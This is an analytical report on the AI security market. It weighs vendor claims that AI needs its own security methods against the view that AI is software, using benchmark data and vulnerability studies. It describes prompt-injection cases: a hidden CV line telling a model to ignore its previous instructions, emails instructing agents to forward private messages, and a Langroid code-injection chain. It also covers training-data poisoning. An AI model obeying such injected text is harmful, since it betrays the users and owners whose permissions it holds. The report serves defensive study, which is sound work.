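# The Market for AI Security and Red-Teaming Services, and the Claim That AI Needs Its Own Security Methods

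## The claim that AI needs its own kind of security

AI security means protecting AI systems from deliberate attacks, whether to steal a model, tamper with its training data, or make it do something its owner doesn't want. HiddenLayer, a startup, specialises in selling this protection, while Palo Alto Networks and Cisco have added it to the network security they already sold. All three tell buyers that the methods developed for ordinary software cannot find, fix or block the weaknesses of AI models, so anyone who relies on AI needs security made for it. Judging that argument depends partly on knowing how well the older methods work on ordinary software.

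### How conventional security deals with a bug

Those older methods, here called conventional security, include programs that scan source code for known kinds of mistake. Hired testers carry out penetration tests, which are authorised, time-limited attempts to break in that end in a list of flaws to fix. Developers patch faulty code by replacing it with corrected code. Access control limits who can reach which data, isolation keeps a compromised program away from everything else, and monitoring looks for signs of an intruder.

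A bug in React, a free library that many websites use, went through most of this cycle in under two weeks. React turns a visitor's request into a function call on the website's server, and a mistake in the code that decoded those requests let a stranger run programs on the server without logging in. According to React's timeline (2025), the researcher Lachlan Davidson reported the flaw on 29 November 2025 through Meta's bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. Meta's researchers confirmed it the next day. The developers had a fix by 1 December and released it on 3 December, together with a severity score of 10.0, the maximum, and a number in CVE, the public list of individual software vulnerabilities. With that number and the list of affected versions, anyone running React could check whether they had the bug and whether they had removed it.

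In the meantime, hosting companies add temporary protection. Vercel's *Summary of CVE-2025-55182* describes new rules for its web application firewall, which inspects incoming traffic and blocks requests that look like attacks. Vercel also told customers in the notice not to rely on the firewall for full protection and to install the patch immediately. Conventional practice therefore uses filtering to reduce the risk until a patch fixes the flaw.

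Researchers then tried to get around the patch. It held against the original attack, but they found two more flaws in the same packages, according to a second notice from React (2025). One could hang a server, and the other could expose source code. The first fix for the hanging was incomplete, so the developers had to issue another. React's team said it is common to find further flaws after a critical bug.

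Patching can also go much worse. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes how, in 2024, a developer saw the first signs of a memory bug in PHP, the programming language behind much of the web. Every possible fix had a drawback: one might break older programs, another might open a new way to crash servers, and another might force changes to many third-party extensions. The security team worked by consensus and could not agree. Work stalled and restarted for months, until outside researchers showed in August 2026 that an attacker could use the bug to run code on a server. The patch came out on 21 October. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure". When vendors contrast AI with software that developers simply patch, their description fits the React case better than this one. In both cases, though, the fault was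 in particular lines of code, and correcting those lines removed it.

### Language models, agents and two ways to attack them

Most of the products in this market protect systems built on language models. A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its behaviour comes from training rather than from rules written by programmers. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, until the predictions are good, and further training gets the model to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. A company that builds a product on the model usually puts its own instructions before the user's text, and often adds documents or web pages. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its output can send messages, run code or change data.

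A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose a developer has trained a model not to reproduce copyrighted song lyrics. If a user asks for a scene in a play where a character sings a copyrighted song from start to finish, and the model writes out the lyrics, that request is a jailbreak.

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model follows as if it were an instruction from its developer or user. The attacker is usually someone other than the user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs against a job description. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model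 complies, the recruiter gets a bad shortlist and doesn't know why. David C says the problem arises because a model handles instructions and data in the same way, as tokens to continue.

Such an attack on a chatbot often does no more than produce a bad answer, but an agent can act on the injected text. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker could do as much harm as someone with direct access to the agent's tools. HiddenLayer researcher Marta Janus makes the same point in publicity for the company's 2026 threat report, calling prompt injection in agents "an operational security risk with direct paths to system compromise".

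### Two distinctions that buyers need

The phrase "AI security" is also used for the use of AI to protect or attack ordinary software. The PHP Foundation, for example, had PHP scanned with Claude Mythos, a model from Anthropic, and uses an OpenAI tool to validate reports of flaws. AI-assisted research has also sent its security team far more reports than before. Between 1 July and late October 2026, the team published 15 CVEs and checked and dismissed over 100 other reports that were wrong, repeated an earlier report or could not be reproduced. In all of this work, AI helped to find and check bugs in conventional code, and no AI system was under attack.

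A December 2025 draft guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has separate headings for securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda based on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 experts, instead defines AI security broadly enough to include AI-powered defensive tools. The experts ranked a standard vocabulary among the ten most cost-effective things the field could work on. The distinction matters to buyers because a product that uses AI to find bugs in a company's website may do nothing to stop a hidden line in a CV from misleading an AI system that reads it.

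Security also differs from safety in that it involves an adversary. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines safety as the avoidance of unintended harm and security as resilience against intentional attack. It gives the example of a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which will no longer match if noise garbles the text. But a person who alters the message can also compute a new checksum, so protecting against that person requires a code that depends on a secret key. Similarly, a model has a safety problem if it gives wrong medical advice because its training data was poor, and a security problem if it gives the same advice because someone planted text in a document it was reading. A long record of good behaviour with ordinary users is evidence of a model's safety but only weak evidence of its security,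 because attackers look for inputs that ordinary users never type.

### What the vendors claim

Pearcy (2025), writing for HiddenLayer, states the claim most fully in *Why Traditional Cybersecurity Won't "Fix" AI*. Pearcy argues that AI fails differently from code and won't be fixed the same way, because a weakness in an AI system is "a learned behavior distributed across billions of parameters", with no faulty line to correct.

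Palo Alto Networks' *Why Traditional Security Fails in the Age of Non-Deterministic AI* argues that conventional software gives the same output for the same input but an AI system may not, so the AI system's exposure to attack changes "in ways that traditional, rule-based security tools simply cannot match". Cisco's *Comparing AI Application Security to Traditional Cybersecurity White Paper* (2025) lists six differences between AI and traditional applications, including unpredictable output, a blurred line between data and code, and agents' ability to act without direct user input.

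The three companies use similar language. Pearcy calls for "a shift in mindset", Cisco for "a paradigm shift", and Palo Alto Networks, in *The Evolution of AI Security*, for "a fundamental shift in security thinking". Each company also sells a remedy. Pearcy's essay ends with HiddenLayer's platform, Cisco's paper with a product called AI Defense, and the Palo Alto Networks post with one called Prisma AIRS. Palo Alto Networks also warns customers against buying a separate tool for every new risk and recommends a single platform, which is what it sells. These commercial interests don't make the claim false, but it needs support from sources other than the companies making it.

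Taken apart, it rests on four premises:

1. AI models have weaknesses with no counterpart in ordinary software.
2. Developers cannot patch these weaknesses as they patch a bug.
3. Conventional tools neither find these weaknesses nor block attacks on them.
4. Products made for AI do.

The vendors argue for the first three in some detail. On patching, Pearcy observes that many supposed fixes only teach a model to avoid certain phrases, and that retraining can change behaviour nobody meant to change. HiddenLayer's chief executive, Chris Sestito, goes further, saying in a podcast promoted on the company's website that a jailbreak it published two years ago still works on every major model. If that is right, it contrasts sharply with React's four days. On tools, HiddenLayer points out that conventional products examine code, binaries (programs in the form a computer runs) and network traffic,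 while a model consists mostly of numbers, which contain none of the patterns a code scanner is built to detect.

Some of the supporting arguments are weaker. A deployed language model's parameters normally stay fixed until its developer releases a new version, although Palo Alto Networks describes AI models as "constantly evolving". Randomness makes a test harder to repeat, but it explains less than the vendors suggest. The recruiter's model would be vulnerable to the hidden line in the CV even if it gave the same answer every time.

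The fourth premise is used to sell products, but it gets the least argument. Cisco includes the need for "purpose-built security measures" in its list of six differences, which puts the conclusion among the reasons for it. The fourth premise is also in tension with the second. If a weakness is spread through billions of parameters and nobody can remove it, a product made for AI cannot remove it either, and can at most make attacks rarer or less harmful. David C accepts that prompt injection may never have a complete fix and warns, "Beware any that claim they can ‘stop’ prompt injection". On this view, security teams should treat it as a residual risk that no product fully removes, and should design systems carefully to limit what an attacker could achieve. A buyer could therefore accept the first three premises and still have no reason to buy a product. How much a given product reduces successful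 attacks has to be measured.

### The view that AI is software

The opposing position is that AI systems are software and need conventional security first, extended where it falls short. Lai and Spring make this case for CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*. They do not deny that AI has problems of its own, but they write that these are "primarily important if the AI-enabled software system is otherwise secure". An attacker who wants to change a model's output can craft an input that causes the change or break into the computer the model runs on, and attackers have long practice at breaking into computers.

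This argument is persuasive for the cases Lai and Spring discuss, such as a car's vision system or a security camera, but less so for an agent that reads email from strangers. An attacker can target such an agent by sending it an email, without breaking into anything, and the agent may carry out the attack with permissions its owner gave it. How much those permissions allow still depends on access control, which is a conventional security method.

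NIST is putting the same view into practice. It is now writing "overlays" for SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls for US federal systems, which long predates the current AI boom. Each overlay adjusts the selection of controls for a particular situation. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* proposes five, covering assistants built on language models, predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents, and developers. (NIST renamed the project in October 2026 to comply with a September executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage.) The project's concept paper, as quoted in Waters (2025), *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems*, acknowledges that AI brings "risks that are distinct from traditional software". NIST is adapting familiar controls to those risks, and the draft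 outline from NIST (2026) assumes that any organisation using the overlays already has a working cybersecurity programme.

Gekker and colleagues take a middle position. They would extend proven methods wherever those apply and build new ones "only where AI-specific risks genuinely demand them". They too have a stake, which they disclose at length: three of them work for Irregular, a company that sells red teaming and security assessments to AI developers and governments, and the paper's recommendations could enlarge its market.

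The two camps agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. Pearcy calls access management, sandboxing and code scanning "essential", and Cisco concedes that AI "is still fundamentally software". They disagree about whether to spend the next part of a security budget on a separate product for AI or on stricter use of controls the organisation already has.

### Who buys, and what

Whether AI needs its own kind of security may depend on the customer. AI labs, which train the leading models and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, buy red teaming, which means testing a system by acting as an adversary. A lab that learns of a weakness can retrain the model, though the result is imperfect. Far more customers are organisations that deploy a model, such as a bank with a customer-service chatbot or a hospital with an agent that handles appointments. They often rent the model from a lab and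 cannot alter it, so they have to work on the text that goes in, what comes out, and which tools the model can reach. These organisations have started to budget for AI security, though often not much. In HiddenLayer's survey for its 2026 report, 91% of organisations had added an AI security budget for 2025, but more than 40% put less than a tenth of their budget into it.

Most of what either customer can buy has a recognisable ancestor in conventional security, and Cisco's paper makes several of the pairings itself.

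| Product | What it does | Conventional counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| AI inventory | Lists the models, agents and datasets in use across an organisation | Inventory of computers and software |
| Supply-chain scanning | Checks downloaded models and datasets for malicious or vulnerable content | Scanning of third-party code |
| Automated red teaming | Sends a model many attack prompts and records which ones work | Automated testing of running software |
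| Human red teaming | Specialists attack a model or a product built on it | Penetration test |
| Filter, sold as a guardrail or AI firewall | Screens a model's inputs and outputs for attacks and sensitive data | Web application firewall, data loss prevention |
| Agent controls | Limit and monitor what an agent does with its tools | Access control, isolation and monitoring |

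## How weaknesses in a model differ from bugs in code

The vendors start from the premises that AI models have weaknesses with no counterpart in ordinary software, and that developers cannot patch these weaknesses the way they patch bugs. Prompt injection is a good test of both premises because it closely resembles SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on databases for which developers now have a complete fix.

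### Why SQL injection has a fix

Programs use the language SQL to fetch and change records in a database. Suppose an online shop looks up its customers by surname. A careless developer has the website write the first part of a query, paste in whatever the visitor typed, and send the result to the database. For a visitor who types Smith, the query is:

`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = 'Smith'`

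An attacker types `x' OR '1'='1` into the same box, and the query becomes:

`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = 'x' OR '1'='1'`

The attacker's first quotation mark ends the surname early, so the database treats the rest as part of the query. Since 1 always equals 1, every customer matches, and the attacker gets the whole table.

A parameterised query prevents this. The developer sends the database a query with a placeholder for the surname, and sends the surname separately. The database determines what the query does before it fills in the placeholder, and then treats the input only as a value to compare. It therefore searches for a customer whose surname is the attacker's text, and finds none. The developer doesn't need to foresee or recognise the attack because, as David C points out, the database can never interpret the input as an instruction.

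The developer of the recruiter's CV-scoring system cannot keep the instruction to score the CV separate from the CV, because both reach the model as one sequence of tokens, which includes the CV's hidden line. Developers can put markers around the CV or train the model to give less weight to commands inside it. Both measures make attacks harder, but the markers are text in the same sequence, and they affect the model only as far as its training makes them. David C describes such measures as attempts to impose a distinction between data and instructions on a technology that has none.

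Both attacks therefore happen because a system treats data as instructions. This counts against the first premise as the vendors word it. David C warns that the resemblance misleads people with experience in web security, who assume that models must also have an equivalent of the parameterised query. Even with a complete fix available, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after they were first described, and safer defaults made the flaw rare only after years of breaches. David C expects a similar wave of breaches if developers build language models into most applications without planning for prompt injection.

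This argument is about how current models take in text and doesn't rule out a future design that keeps data and instructions apart.

### The inherently confusable deputy

David C prefers a different comparison, with an older type of flaw called the confused deputy. A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer permissions tricks into using its own permissions on their behalf. The flaw has its own entry in CWE, the public catalogue of software weakness types. For example, a reporting program on a shared computer may be allowed to write to the company's billing file when ordinary users are not. A user asks the program to save a report and names the billing file as the destination. If the program checks only its own permissions, it overwrites the billing file.

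The fix is to have the program check whether the user also has permission to write to that file. This works because the operating system records who made each request, and the user can't change that record by rewording the request.

An agent that handles someone's email is also a deputy. It has its owner's permissions and reads text from both the owner and strangers. But it has to work out from that text whose instructions to follow, and the attacker writes part of it, so David C calls language models "inherently confusable". A developer can fix a classical confused deputy but can only reduce the risk from a language model. David C suggests that if an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the task may be a poor use for a language model.

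### Weaknesses in the rest of the system

Prompt injection might be unusually hard to remove compared with other weaknesses of AI systems. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US research institute RAND, covers a wider range of weaknesses. Most lists of AI security problems start from what attackers do, but this study starts from the parts of a generative AI system. It identifies 31 classes of vulnerability in the training data, the step that splits text into tokens, the layers of calculation inside the model, and the interfaces people use. It concludes that most of these classes differ fundamentally from traditional software flaws, because they come from the training data, the learning process, or trade-offs in what developers train a model to do.

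The RAND team rates the training data as the greatest overall risk. If an attacker plants text in that data, the model can learn a harmful behaviour from it and carry that behaviour into every product that uses the model. Developers can delete a malicious library from an ordinary program, but a model that has learned from planted text has no separate piece to delete. Its developer must either find the text and retrain the model, or train the model further and test whether the behaviour has gone. The team also highlights the routes that prompt injection uses, where outside text reaches a finished model, such as systems that fetch documents for the model to read.

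The RAND findings support a qualified version of the second premise. Alhajjar and colleagues describe many of the vulnerabilities as only partly patchable, so developers may be able to patch others in the usual way. They also write that some architectural weaknesses in traditional computing similarly persist across versions. The number 31 matters little because it depends on how finely one divides the system. A map of where things can go wrong also doesn't show how often attackers exploit each weakness.

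### What Vassilev's proof shows

A stronger version of the second premise would be that no defence against malicious prompts can ever be complete, however good the engineering. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, argues for this mathematically in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025). He extends Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which showed that no finite set of rules can prove every true statement of mathematics. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the paper in May 2026, and NIST announced it the following month as proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt.

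The argument begins with an organisation's policy on which prompts its AI system should refuse. Vassilev models the guardrails as a checker, a program that receives a statement and a proposed proof and accepts only if the statement is true and the proof is valid. In the first version of the theorem, prompts can be of any length and computing power is unlimited. The proof has three steps.

1. The policy must block infinitely many prompts. If there were a longest one, an attacker could put a harmless sentence about the weather in front of it, followed by "Ignore this", and get a longer prompt that is just as unacceptable.
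2. For any number n, only finitely many programs are n bits long or shorter, and each of them outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many unacceptable prompts, infinitely many of them have no program that short. For each such prompt x, the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n" is true.
3. Suppose the checker could verify such a statement for some large n. Then one could write a program that goes through all unacceptable prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts one, and outputs the prompt in question. This program consists of a fixed part plus the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write down (20 bits when n is a million). So for large n the program is much shorter than n, yet it outputs a prompt that supposedly has no program that short. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement, although it is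 true of infinitely many prompts.

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin used the same reasoning in 1974 to restate Gödel's theorem. Vassilev concludes from it that no policy will stop every adversarial prompt.

That last step is weaker than the announcement suggests. The statement that the checker cannot verify is about the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt. To block a prompt, a guardrail has to judge whether it asks for something forbidden, which doesn't require knowing this length, and the prompts in the proof come from the set that the policy already blocks. A guardrail that refused every prompt would withstand every attack, so the conclusion can hold only if guardrails must let ordinary requests through, and the proof never uses that requirement. The theorem shows that there are truths about prompts that no checker can prove, but this alone doesn't show that an attack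 will succeed.

Real systems also accept only a limited amount of text at once, so the number of possible prompts is finite, and in principle someone could check them all. Vassilev gives a second version of the theorem for this case, and adds that the limits are now so large that the Earth doesn't have the resources to test every string that fits.

Vassilev's better argument is an informal one about ambiguity. The paper gives the example "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks", which could come from someone interested in history, a student of cryptography, or a thief. A guardrail has to either refuse the first two or help the thief. Attackers can create the same uncertainty on purpose with verse, role play, extreme politeness, or pictures made of typed characters. Since people can phrase a request in endlessly many ways, a finite list of rules will miss some phrasings.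 Even without Gödel's theorems, this argument makes it very likely that every useful guardrail has gaps.

Even if NIST's reading is correct, the theorem wouldn't distinguish AI from ordinary software. Rice's theorem, known since the 1950s, shows that no program can decide for every other program whether it behaves in some specified way, such as never leaking a password. Despite this limit, developers write programs that are hard to break into.

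Vassilev's proof does not establish how hard it is to find a working attack. Vassilev notes that the proof does not include a method for constructing one, and that updating the guardrails against each newly found prompt makes attackers' work harder. Vassilev told NIST that the aim is "to reach a state where the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers ...". Only testing can show whether a given system has reached that state.

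### The arithmetic of persistence

If a shop's website pastes the surnames users type straight into its database queries, an attacker who types the right text will get the customer table every time. An attack on a model may fail nine times and work on the tenth, so testers report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. A low rate can understate the risk because attackers can try again.

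Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p. It then fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next, the probability that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If the defender cuts the success rate to 0.1%, that probability falls to just under 10%, but an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts is back at 63%. Reducing the rate tenfold means the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. This helps the defender if each attempt costs money or risks discovery, but it helps little if a program can make the attempts for almost nothing.

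Real attempts are rarely independent, and published tests show how far off the formula can be. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan on an Anthropic model from late 2025. VentureBeat gives figures for its successor, Opus 4.6, when it operated a computer through the screen as a person would. Anthropic reports a similar test of Opus 5 in that model's system card of July 2026. (A system card is the document in which a lab publishes its tests of a new model.)

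| Test | Success per attempt | Prediction if attempts were independent | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 38% after 10 attempts, 99% after 100 | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Opus 4.6, computer use, no safeguards | 17.8% | Almost 100% after 200 | 78.6% after 200 |
| Opus 5, computer use, no safeguards | 0.54% | About 9 of 14 scenarios broken after 200 attempts at each | 1 of 14 scenarios broken |

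In all three tests, repeated attempts helped the attacker less than the formula predicts. The Opus 5 test shows why. Its rate of 0.54% corresponds to 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in the same scenario, where the attacker succeeded about once in 13 attempts. The other 13 scenarios each withstood all 200 attempts. The average rate hides this difference, so a company whose use of the model resembles the weak scenario has a serious problem, while one whose use resembles the others may have very little to worry about, at least from this attacker. Opus 4.6's results also varied by kind of work. According to VentureBeat, it withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment.

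Other departures from independence help the attacker. Someone who studies each failure has a better chance on the next attempt, so p rises with k. An attacker can also spread attempts over many victims. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, gives the example of an attacker who sends a thousand inboxes an email with hidden instructions to forward private messages. If such an attack succeeds 0.1% of the time, it will compromise one agent on average, whether or not the results are independent. But agents that run the same model tend to fail on the same text, so the attacker may well get either no mailboxes or a great many at once.

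However, repeated failures give the defender a chance to notice the attacker and cut them off. The formula is most useful as a rough guide to what a small percentage means when nobody is watching for failures and the attacker chooses inputs more or less at random.

### Unpatchable flaws in conventional computing

Even if the second premise is true, it may not support the vendors' conclusion, because conventional security already copes with some flaws that nobody can patch. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, gives two examples.

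Spectre is a class of flaws in modern processors. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions will come next and runs them early. When the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the work leaves traces in its fast memory. A hostile program can infer secrets from those traces by timing its own reads of data. Chip makers can't remove the prediction without making processors much slower.

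The other example is the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which the networks that make up the internet use to exchange information about which addresses they can reach. In its basic form, BGP doesn't verify this information, so a network that announces someone else's addresses, by accident or on purpose, can receive traffic meant for those addresses. The weakness is well known, but too much of the internet depends on BGP for anyone to replace it.

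In both cases, Sinha and colleagues write, the industry patches particular exploits where it can, adds safeguards that make attacks harder, and relies on several layers of defence. They recommend the same for AI. They would treat a weakness such as prompt injection as a class that nobody expects to eliminate, like an entry in CWE, and each specific way of exploiting it as a separate vulnerability, like a CVE. They also see an advantage over BGP, because organisations that use AI have not yet locked themselves into insecure designs and could still standardise on better ones.

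This is a good answer to the argument that unpatchable weaknesses must need an entirely new kind of security, but it is less reassuring about the amount of work involved. Sinha and colleagues accept that most conventional vulnerabilities, unlike Spectre and BGP, have workable fixes, often small changes to code, while many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have none. For example, researchers have known for over a decade how to alter images so that an AI system misclassifies them, and have made little progress in preventing it.

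Attacks on AI models can also require less of the attacker than attacks on conventional systems. Exploiting Spectre requires running code on the victim's processor, and exploiting BGP requires influence over a network. Prompt injection can require only a sentence in a place where an agent will read it. Vassilev told NIST that exploits for unknown flaws in traditional software have often taken the resources of a state, while AI systems accept ordinary human language, which offers limitless ways to hide a purpose. The difference may be shrinking, since AI now finds bugs in conventional code too, as it did in PHP.

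### How far training has reduced prompt injection

A developer who cannot remove a weakness may still be able to make it much harder to exploit. Anthropic's July 2026 card compares Opus 5 with its predecessor, Opus 4.8, with both models reasoning before they answered. The share of successful attempts fell from 7.03% to 0.56% in coding, from 7.14% to 0.54% in computer use, and from 31.5% to 3.70% in a web browser. Extra safeguards were switched off for both models, so the improvement came from the models themselves.

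The September card for Fable 5.1 reports results for several kinds of attack on the same model, so they can be compared. These results were also measured without Anthropic's "probes", filters that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Source of the attacks | Success per attempt | After repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, 37 scenarios | 1,804 stored attacks from public competitions | 0.1% | 0.7% after 10, 1.0% after 15 |
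| Computer use, 14 scenarios | Shade, an automated attacker | 0.07% | 2 scenarios broken after 200 attempts at each |
| Browser use, 110 scenarios | Attacks developed against the older Opus 4.7 | 2.64% | 10 scenarios broken after 10 attempts at each |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Shade | 9.26% | 31 scenarios broken after 200 attempts at each |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | A stronger version of Shade | 56.87% | 38 scenarios broken after 200 attempts at each |

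Attack success rates against a single model thus range from under 0.1% to more than 50%. The benchmark in the first row measures how well a model resists known attacks. People wrote these attacks against other models, and Gray Swan selected them because they worked on several. On this benchmark, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others.

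Shade, which Gray Swan also makes, learns from experience. Gray Swan trained the older version on the 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on the newer models. The stronger version trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Against Opus 5 on the same 40 scenarios, the older Shade succeeded in 2.68% of attempts and the stronger one in 90.93%. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, because the attacker practises on the scenarios in which it is then scored and gets 200 attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know the details of their target, and repeated attempts may give them away. Still, only the attacker changed between the two tests. A success rate therefore depends on the attacker as well as the model, and a low one can go out of date without any change to the model.

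Fable 5.1 did not answer every request itself. When one of Anthropic's filters flags a request as possible hacking, the older Opus 4.8 answers it instead. In the test with the stronger Shade, this happened to about 64% of requests, and every successful attack came through Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly. The filters meant to prevent hacking had therefore made the product more vulnerable to a different kind of misuse. Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact. Sonnet 5, which never passed on a request in the earlier coding test, had the lowest attack success rate against the stronger Shade, at 19.47%.

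Comparing companies is harder still, because results depend on the test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's own tests from August 2026. Users who tried to override the instructions of the GPT-5.6 Sol model succeeded in about 0.05% of simulated attacks, but instructions hidden in emails, web pages and other material succeeded in 3.77%. Hidden instructions succeeded slightly less often against its sister models, Terra (3.32%) and Luna (2.94%). The ranking was reversed on the Gray Swan benchmark in Anthropic's July card, where attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. Even on that benchmark, Opus 5's figure for 15 attempts rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September, after Anthropic had included more attacks and allowed requests to pass to older models.

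The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gave the most optimistic reading of these results, pointing out that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic's strongest safeguards were switched on for that result, and without them attackers succeeded in 11 scenarios. Even with the safeguards on, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 2.3%, by a standard statistical rule that sets the upper limit at 3/n when no failure occurs in n independent trials. That limit applies only to scenarios and attackers like those in the test.

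## What recorded flaws and breaches in AI products consist of

Benchmarks measure how often an attack on a model succeeds, but not what share of the security problems in AI products comes from such attacks. In public lists of software flaws, most entries for AI products are ordinary coding mistakes. Penetration testers report much more prompt injection, while companies that have suffered breaches often blame weak access controls and the systems around the model. These sources differ largely because each covers only some kinds of security problems.

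### Ordinary mistakes in AI software

Maintainers of a software package can disclose a flaw by publishing a security advisory, which lists the affected versions and any fix. GitHub, a site where developers share source code, keeps a database of these advisories. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) searched it for advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned language models, companies such as OpenAI, or tools for building agents. They found 295 advisories, covering 133 packages.

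Advisories usually carry one or more CWE labels for the type of weakness. The most common label was code injection, with 24 advisories, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialisation with 22 each. In both kinds of injection, a program runs text that an attacker supplied. Deserialisation loads stored data back into a program, and it is unsafe when the stored file can contain instructions that run as it loads. SQL injection, which has had a complete fix for years, appeared 11 times. Shifat and colleagues found no new class of coding weakness among the flaws. About four in five of the flaws had a fix by the time the team collected the data.

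The advisories provide good evidence about the code around models but little about the models themselves. Each advisory describes a defect in a particular package and takes its label from an existing catalogue. If a model follows a hidden instruction in a CV, there may be no defective package to write an advisory about. The keyword search was also imprecise, since 35 of the 295 advisories concerned packages that have little to do with language models.

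### How an attacker reaches an ordinary flaw through a model

A CWE label identifies the mistake in the code but not the attacker's route to it, and that route can run through a model. Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, give an example from Langroid, a toolkit for building agents. One of its agents answers questions about a collection of documents, and sometimes has to do a calculation on a table of data. The attack has four steps:

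1. The attacker gives the agent text that persuades it to include a malicious expression in its plan for answering.
2. The model writes that expression in the field meant for the calculation.
3. Langroid passes the field to `pandas.eval()`, a function that evaluates text as a formula.
4. The expression can then run commands on the computer and may give the attacker control of it.

The coding mistake is in step 3, where the program evaluates untrusted text. This is code injection, and a code scanner can look for it if someone has configured the scanner to treat a model's output as untrusted. A developer can also fix it, for example by allowing only simple arithmetic in that field. After such a fix, an attacker may still be able to get the model to write the malicious expression, but Langroid will no longer run it.

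Shifat and colleagues wanted to know how common such routes are. The advisory format doesn't record whether a model was involved, so they took a random sample of 100 advisories about language-model software and the tools that often support it. Two of the researchers labelled each one by hand, using the ten categories of risk for language-model applications published by OWASP, a non-profit best known for its list of the worst risks to websites.

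| OWASP category | What it covers | Advisories out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | Compromised or vulnerable models, data, tools and third-party code | 44 |
| Excessive agency | A model with more permissions or independence than is safe | 20 |
| Prompt injection | Input that changes a model's behaviour in ways its developer didn't intend | 18 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Exposure of private or confidential data | 17 |
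| Unbounded consumption | Use that exhausts computing resources or runs up costs | 17 |
| Improper output handling | Programs that use a model's output without checking it | 12 |
| Data and model poisoning | Tampering with training data or stored reference data | 7 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the numerical indexes that models use to search documents | 1 |

The numbers add up to more than 100 because 37 advisories received several labels. The largest category, supply-chain risk (44%), is also the vaguest, because almost any flaw in an open-source package counts as one for the companies that build on it. The figure doesn't mean that attackers had tampered with 44 packages.

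Of the 18 advisories that involve prompt injection, 13 also involve excessive agency, improper output handling or both. In these cases, as in the Langroid example, the attacker's text misleads the model, and a program uses the model's output without checking it or gives the model too much power. In total, 29 of the 100 advisories carry at least one of these three labels. The labels on the other 71 don't indicate that an attacker would exploit the model's behaviour or permissions, although seven of those advisories involve poisoned data.

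### How many flaws need a model

Ma and colleagues used a stricter test, counting only flaws that an attacker cannot exploit without involving a language model. They collected 2,888 known vulnerabilities in the 230 open-source components listed on Huntr, a site that pays for reports of flaws in AI software. Five researchers then read the descriptions, patches and any code that demonstrated an attack. Only 41 of the flaws, or 1.4%, met this test. Another 75 were in systems built on language models but did not depend on the model, and the team judged the remaining 2,772 unrelated to language models. They left doubtful cases out of the 41, so the true number may be somewhat higher.

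In 20 of the 41 cases, a program ran code or a formula that the model wrote. In seven, a program ran a database query from the model, and in another seven, the model chose a tool or filled in the tool's settings. In the last seven, a program displayed or interpreted the model's output unsafely.

These flaws are rare, but just over half were rated "critical", the top severity rating. That share is 30 percentage points higher than for conventional flaws according to the paper's abstract, and 35 points higher according to its main text. The high ratings are unsurprising, since most of the 41 flaws let an attacker's text reach something that runs code, queries a database or operates a tool.

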